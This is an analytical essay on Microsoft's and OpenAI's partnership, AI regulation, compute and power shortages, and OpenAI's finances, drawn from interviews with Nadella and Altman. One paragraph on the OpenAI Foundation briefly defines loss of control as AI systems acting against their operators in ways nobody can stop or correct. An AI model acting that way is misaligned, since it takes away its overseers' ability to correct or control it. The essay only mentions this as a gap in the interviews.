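Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Microsoft therefore didn't have a free choice about whether to duplicate OpenAI's work, though Nadella presented the decision not to as discipline. In April 2025 Suleyman was still defending that decision by saying that building the largest models was very expensive and could be duplicative,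 as NBC San Diego reported.

The October deal lifted the restriction on Microsoft's independent model development. Goldman and Kahn's report on Suleyman's new superintelligence team came out on 6 November 2025, a week after Nadella had told Gerstner that Microsoft had a frontier model for free. The following week, Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft was training its own models while holding rights to OpenAI's technology. TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella's Dwarkesh interview reveals Microsoft's AI strategy* (2025) interpreted this as a hedge against OpenAI stagnating. Suleyman has since credited the October contract with letting Microsoft train frontier models independently, according to The Executive Brief's *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman says superintelligence is near, but Microsoft must stand alone*.

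Nadella's 2024 argument was sound as long as Microsoft could count on OpenAI's models indefinitely. Once its rights to them were set to end in 2032, Microsoft needed a replacement by then, and a good research team takes years to build. Gerstner didn't ask about this in the second interview, even though the terms he explained to listeners included Microsoft's permission to pursue AGI on its own.

### Common standards, and fifty state laws

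Gerstner ended the 2024 interview by asking about open and closed models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anybody can download and run it, while a closed model stays on the developer's computers. Nadella considered the choice a matter of business strategy rather than religion. He thought Meta was smart to give its models away, and that a group of companies might do this better than any one of them, as Microsoft, IBM and Oracle had done by supporting the Linux operating system.

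He treated safety as a separate issue and thought the same legal and safety standards should apply to both kinds of model. He said no government or society would tolerate a "wait and see" approach to AI safety. He said national governments would have a large say in how models develop, and AI safety organisations would set common standards.

Equal standards are harder to apply to open models than to closed ones. If a closed model helps people make weapons, its developer can block the requests or withdraw the model the same day, whereas the developer of an open model can't recall the copies. A common standard would therefore have to rely mostly on requirements that apply before release. The October deal made this more relevant to OpenAI by allowing it to publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria.

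A year later, the discussion was about who should regulate AI. Gerstner regretted that Congress had dropped Senator Ted Cruz's proposal to override state AI laws, and blamed Senator Marsha Blackburn and the spread of "doomerism" in Washington. The opposition was much wider, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. He then asked about Colorado's AI Act, which he said would create a new class of litigants by letting anybody claim that a chatbot had discriminated against them.

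Altman said of the Colorado law, "I literally don't know what we're supposed to do", and called a patchwork of 50 state laws a big mistake. The act, as Colorado passed it in 2024, requires developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. An engineer can't easily test for reasonable care, so Altman's confusion is understandable. But Gerstner's worry about litigants was misplaced, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the act and individuals have no right to sue under it.

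Nadella was less worried for his own company. He said Microsoft and OpenAI would find a way to comply but a startup might not, so the federal government should deal with safety concerns. He would also have liked a common framework with the European Union. One of the others, probably Altman, told him not to expect one soon.

The main argument for state laws is that Congress hasn't supplied an alternative. Cruz's proposal would have held back the states for years without replacing their rules with federal ones. States can also try different approaches, and lawmakers elsewhere can copy the ones that work. Nadella's concern for startups is a good reason to write exemptions, which states can do. California's law on the most advanced models, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a month before the interview,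 but none of the speakers mentioned it.

By early December 2026 there was still no federal framework. The publication Transformer described three major proposals in Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so if one passes, companies will have to follow a federal standard as well as the patchwork of state laws.

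### The Foundation and loss of control

The OpenAI Foundation started with about $130 billion of OpenAI stock, by Gerstner's figure, and planned to direct the first $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". Altman said that companies will do most of the good that AI can do, but that market forces don't quite work in some areas. In health, he wanted to cure diseases and make the data widely available. Resilience could include cyber defence, AI safety research and studies of the economy.

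The $25 billion is nearly a fifth of the Foundation's stock, but Altman didn't say how quickly it would be spent or how much would go to safety research. The Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it will have the most money for dealing with AI's side effects if OpenAI sells a lot of AI.

Neither interview has much on loss of control, the risk that AI systems will act against their operators' wishes and nobody will be able to stop or correct them. Nadella's 2024 answer on safety was about standards and national security. Altman came closest to the subject in 2025, when he said that things "may get a little strange" and that companies wouldn't deal with all of it in the course of their business. He expected some "choppiness" on the way to a very good outcome. The speakers discussed superintelligence as a product Microsoft could help distribute or as a source of new science. Under the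 October deal, Microsoft's rights extended to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but Gerstner didn't ask what the guardrails would be.

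## Demand for compute and the shortage of power

Microsoft will need a great many chips, and the buildings and electricity to run them, to supply the $250 billion of Azure services that OpenAI agreed to buy. In both interviews, Nadella said Microsoft had enough chips but was short of power.

### Buying some chips every year

In December 2024 Nadella still believed in scaling laws, though he expected each step up to get harder because spreading one training run over more and more machines is difficult. He was excited about o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It uses more compute for each question, but customers pay for the extra compute, and OpenAI can use the outputs to train the next model.

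Nadella got his rule for buying chips from Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Microsoft writes off the hardware over about six years, so Nadella thought it best to buy some every year instead of a huge batch at once, according to Wallstreetcn's text. New chips go to training, and a year later they move to inference, which means answering users' requests. For example, a company with 600,000 chips would buy 100,000 a year. It would always own some of the newest chips, and it could correct a bad forecast the following year.

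Nadella was also cautious because of the winner's curse, in which rivals can cheaply copy a model that was expensive to build. He expected the lasting advantages to be in applications, and asked why he should spend heavily on a small lead in models. He said that doubling a model's capability every year would be meaningless if he couldn't sell the result.

Microsoft's buying has not been steady since then. Gerstner said in 2024 that its capital spending had been $20 billion in 2020 and might reach $70 billion in 2025. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend about $170 billion in calendar 2026. This growth weakens the protection Nadella's rule offers. The newest batch of chips is a sixth of a company's fleet if it buys the same number every year, but just over half if it doubles its purchases every year.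 In the second case, most of the cost is still unrecovered if demand falls.

Nadella attributed the fast buying to ChatGPT, which he said took everyone by surprise. Microsoft had to catch up, so it rented capacity from companies such as CoreWeave. He called this a one-time thing. Nearly two years later, Microsoft was still catching up and waiting for capacity from other companies.

### Chips without power

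In 2024, the hosts asked whether Microsoft still had supply constraints. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) quotes Nadella's reply: "I am power [constrained], yes, I'm not chip-supply constrained." The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft had bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, more than twice as many as any other customer. Nadella was optimistic about the first half of 2025 and thought Microsoft would be "in better shape going into 2026".

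His better-known remark of October 2025 was therefore consistent with his earlier view. Gerstner asked Nadella and Altman whether they agreed with Huang that a glut of compute was almost impossible in the next two to three years. Nadella said that cycles of supply and demand were hard to predict, and that his problem was finishing buildings fast enough and close to power. Without them, he said, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory". He didn't have enough "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling already in place for chips.

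Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* described this as a shortage of electricity, which is close but not exact, because a region can have spare electricity but no finished data centre connected to it.

A factory can make a chip in months and ship it anywhere, but a data centre has to be built where the grid can supply it. The owner needs land, permits and a grid connection, and the utility may first have to build a substation or new lines. The owner then has to install transformers, backup power and cooling. Much of this work has to happen in order. Nadella told analysts in autumn 2024 that data centres "don't get built overnight", according to ITPro's *Data center constraints pinch as Microsoft reports soaring AI demand*.

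The building also has to suit chips that don't exist when construction starts. In November 2025 Nadella told Patel that Nvidia's planned Vera Rubin Ultra would have very different power density and cooling requirements, and that Microsoft therefore shouldn't build everything to one specification.

If chips last six years, $1 billion worth of them loses about $83 million in value over six idle months. Microsoft also lost sales because it was short of compute. It had just reported Azure growth of 39%, and when Gerstner suggested that growth could have been 41% or 42% with more compute, Nadella replied, "Absolutely." The extra two or three points would have been worth roughly $300 million to $500 million that quarter.

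Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) asked why, then, Microsoft would order more chips, and pointed out that Nadella hadn't said how many data centres were affected. If Amazon and Google had the same trouble, customers couldn't escape it by changing clouds. The best reply is that Microsoft keeps opening data centres, and a new one would also be wasted without chips. But Nadella partly agreed with the criticism. He told Gerstner he didn't want to be plugging in one generation of Nvidia chips when the next was already in full production, which could happen with chips kept in storage.

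Microsoft has repeatedly underestimated how long the shortage would last. In autumn 2024 Nadella expected supply and demand to begin to match in the first half of 2025. In January 2025 Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that Microsoft had been "short power and space" but that capacity would be roughly in line with near-term demand by the end of June, according to CFO Dive. Microsoft was still short in October 2025. A year later, Hood said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

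The mistake was mostly about demand, because Microsoft did build data centres. *Microsoft's AI buildout* (Hess, 2026) reported 88 new ones in July, and *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reported that the company added 24 more in the quarter to 30 September. Microsoft's engineers also got more work out of its existing chips. *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (格隆汇, 2026) reported that Hood credited them with freeing up capacity, which helped Azure grow by 48%.

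Power may now be less of a bottleneck than it was. In the last quarter of 2024, more than half of Microsoft's spending on cloud and AI infrastructure went to long-lived assets, such as buildings. In the quarter to September 2026, about three quarters of its capital spending went to short-lived ones, mainly chips. Having more finished buildings to fill would explain this shift, though higher memory prices would have a similar effect. But some space was still late. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that capital spending in the quarter was $45.2 billion, against a forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood attributed the difference to delays in capacity from third parties.

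### Demand at what price?

Gerstner asked Altman whether there would ever be enough compute. Altman answered that the question makes no sense without a price, just as nobody can say how much energy the world wants without saying what it costs. He said that if the price of a unit of intelligence fell 100-fold tomorrow, use would rise much more than 100-fold.

Altman's argument holds only if use grows faster than the price falls, which economists call elastic demand. If the price falls 100-fold, a company that spends $1 million a year on AI will spend $2 million if it uses 200 times as much, but only $500,000 if it uses 50 times as much. Nadella mentioned the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. This pattern has often held for computing, but it is not guaranteed to hold at every price. Altman also thought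 people might pay a higher price for much smarter models if those models could cure cancer or discover new physics.

Nadella credited Altman with the idea that intelligence grows as the logarithm of compute. If one step up in ability takes ten times the compute, an answer that costs $1 at one level costs $10 at the next and $100 at the one after. Nadella concluded that the industry has to keep getting more tokens from each dollar and watt, and Altman hoped that researchers would find better scaling laws.

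Falling costs can offset much of this. Altman said the cost of a given level of intelligence had been dropping about 40-fold a year. At that rate, the $100 answer would cost $2.50 a year later.

He introduced the figure with "let's say", so he probably meant it as a rough average. Small errors in it compound quickly. If costs fell only tenfold a year, the same answer would cost $10 after one year, and after three years it would cost 64 times as much as it would at his rate.

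### $1.4 trillion of promises

The tensest moment in either interview came when Gerstner asked how OpenAI, with a reported $13 billion of revenue, could commit to spending $1.4 trillion on compute. He listed $500 billion for Nvidia, apparently $300 billion each for AMD and Oracle, and the Azure purchases. He said the money was due over four or five years. Over five, that would be $280 billion a year, more than 20 times OpenAI's reported revenue.

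Altman said OpenAI's revenue was well above $13 billion, then added, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer". He thought many of the people worrying about OpenAI's compute on Twitter would be thrilled to own its shares. He said one of the few appeals of going public was that people predicting OpenAI's collapse could short the stock and lose money.

Altman was irritated, but he also explained his reasoning. He was betting that ChatGPT would keep growing and that OpenAI would become an important AI cloud, sell consumer devices and make money from automated science. He admitted that "we might screw it up," but argued that without the compute, OpenAI certainly couldn't earn the revenue. He said it had increased its compute perhaps tenfold in a year, and that another tenfold increase might bring in nearly ten times the revenue.

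Altman's offer to find a buyer partly answered the question, since OpenAI pays for much of its compute by selling shares, but it showed only that investors were optimistic. When he disputed the revenue figure, he seems to have meant the current pace rather than the total for the year. He wrote on X the following week that OpenAI would end 2025 at an annual rate of more than $20 billion, and that the commitments ran over about eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Revenue for 2025 did come to $13 billion, against $34 billion of spending, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

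Nadella's defence, that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it, held for 2025, when revenue exceeded the company's own target, but it looks weaker now. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. A company's internal projections can be more ambitious than the plans it shows investors, so OpenAI may still have beaten every plan Nadella saw.

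The slowdown also casts doubt on Altman's claim about compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said growth was slow in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the company released GPT-5.6 Sol in June (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). He also credited coding tools and a new work application. So revenue depended on having products people wanted as well as enough chips.

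OpenAI's commitments are still enormous, but they are smaller relative to its revenue than before. Deutscher cites a July 2026 report that puts its chip and data centre commitments at more than $665 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the current pace. Gerstner's figures implied more than 100 years. The lower total may count only firm contracts, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI has cut its plans.

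Altman told Gerstner that he had no date in mind for taking OpenAI public. When Gerstner suggested that the company might have revenue of $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman replied, "How about 27?" Gerstner calculated that at ten times revenue OpenAI would be worth $1 trillion, and that selling 10% to 20% of it would raise $100 billion to $200 billion. Altman liked the idea of letting ordinary people buy shares.

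OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September, Altman ruled out listing in 2026, and the target is now the first half of 2027. To take in $100 billion over that year, OpenAI would have to roughly triple its current pace by December.

OpenAI also needs cash in the meantime. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Investors had already sent $11 billion of the $20 billion by early November, enough for about three months at the 2026 burn rate. A larger round in March raised $122 billion, so OpenAI isn't about to run out. Still, in a December memo, Brockman told staff to put near-term revenue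 ahead of user numbers. He also told them to plan for the next six months instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI", but many of OpenAI's compute contracts last far longer.

### Gluts and circular deals

Altman was more worried about a glut than Nadella. "There will come a glut for sure," he said, whether in two to three years or five to six, and probably more than once. He blamed human psychology, bubbles and a complicated supply chain. He said a very cheap source of energy would hurt everyone who had signed long contracts at today's prices, and the falling costs he had been celebrating could hurt them too. He expected that a consumer device would someday run a model as capable as GPT-5 or GPT-6 without a data centre.

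Altman's prediction of a glut is compatible with his promise to buy $1.4 trillion of compute, though it was odd to hear so soon afterward. Gerstner recalled that after the crash of 2000 and 2001, the internet grew far bigger than anyone had estimated. That is reassuring about the technology but little comfort to any particular company, since many of the firms that built the early internet went bankrupt. Microsoft had not experienced a glut by late 2026, and the earliest date in Altman's range is the end of 2027.

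Circular deals could make a glut worse. Gerstner brought up OpenAI's agreement with AMD, in which the chip maker offered about 10% of its shares as part of a sale, and a similar one with Nvidia. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the laboratory never finds customers, the chip maker loses both its sales and the value of its investment.

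Nadella answered that suppliers have always lent money to customers, though some of the new forms were "exotic" and investors should scrutinise them. The test, he said, was whether people wanted the final product, and so far they did. He also denied that Microsoft had booked its own investment in OpenAI as revenue. He said Azure's revenue came from running ChatGPT and from the APIs, while the training investment had bought Microsoft its shares. He had told the hosts much the same in 2024.

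He was less convincing when he said that Microsoft hadn't had to do any of this. He immediately went on to describe giving OpenAI compute in return for equity, or selling it compute at "great pricing" to help it get started. Both are ways for a supplier to finance a customer, even if the accounts were in order. Less than three weeks later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure compute.

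Nadella's test is the right one, but the final demand needed to meet it keeps growing. Herrera reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* that in July Nadella declined to call this a bubble, but said that AI has to raise GDP for the story to end well.

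### A fleet for any customer

Gerstner reminded Nadella of headlines from a year earlier about Microsoft pulling back on AI infrastructure, and asked whether the company had been too conservative. Without answering directly, Nadella said Microsoft had decided to build a "fungible" fleet, one that can switch between training and inference, serve customers in many places and add each new generation of chips.

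This sometimes meant turning OpenAI down. Nadella said Altman might want a single dedicated data centre of several gigawatts for training, which made sense for OpenAI but not for Azure. If OpenAI finished its training run or moved to another supplier, Microsoft would be left with a giant site that few others could use. Smaller sites near customers can take on other work. So Microsoft let OpenAI buy that capacity elsewhere and kept what Nadella called a significant share of OpenAI's business.

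Nadella also wanted compute for Microsoft's own products, because the Copilots earn higher margins than Azure. He found it strange that investors were so fixated on "one little thing called Azure". Stanciuc reported in July 2026 that Copilot was getting chips ahead of Azure customers. That makes sense for shareholders, but it may annoy companies that have built their software on Azure.

One objection is that caution slowed Microsoft's growth in 2025 and sent business to Oracle, CoreWeave and other newcomers, some of which borrow heavily and accept thin margins. Nadella replied that "at scale, nothing is a commodity". He said that running the world's largest AI workload teaches a company to cut costs faster than its rivals can, which protects its margins. Results since then support him so far. Azure's growth has sped up, and Hood expects Microsoft to keep generating more cash than it spends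 in the year to June 2027, while Meta's free cash flow has already turned negative. But a flexible fleet is mainly insurance against a fall in demand, which hasn't happened.

Nadella's other reason for confidence was the backlog, the work customers have signed for but Microsoft hasn't yet delivered. In October 2025 it was about $400 billion, with an average duration of two years, and he said it was pretty diversified. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put it at $677 billion a year later, up 73%. The $250 billion from OpenAI came after the October 2025 figure and could account for most of the increase.

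The backlog is therefore safer than a sales forecast, but it still depends on the customers being able to pay. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's compute by May 2033, whether or not it uses the compute. OpenAI has promised more than five times as much but is missing its revenue targets.
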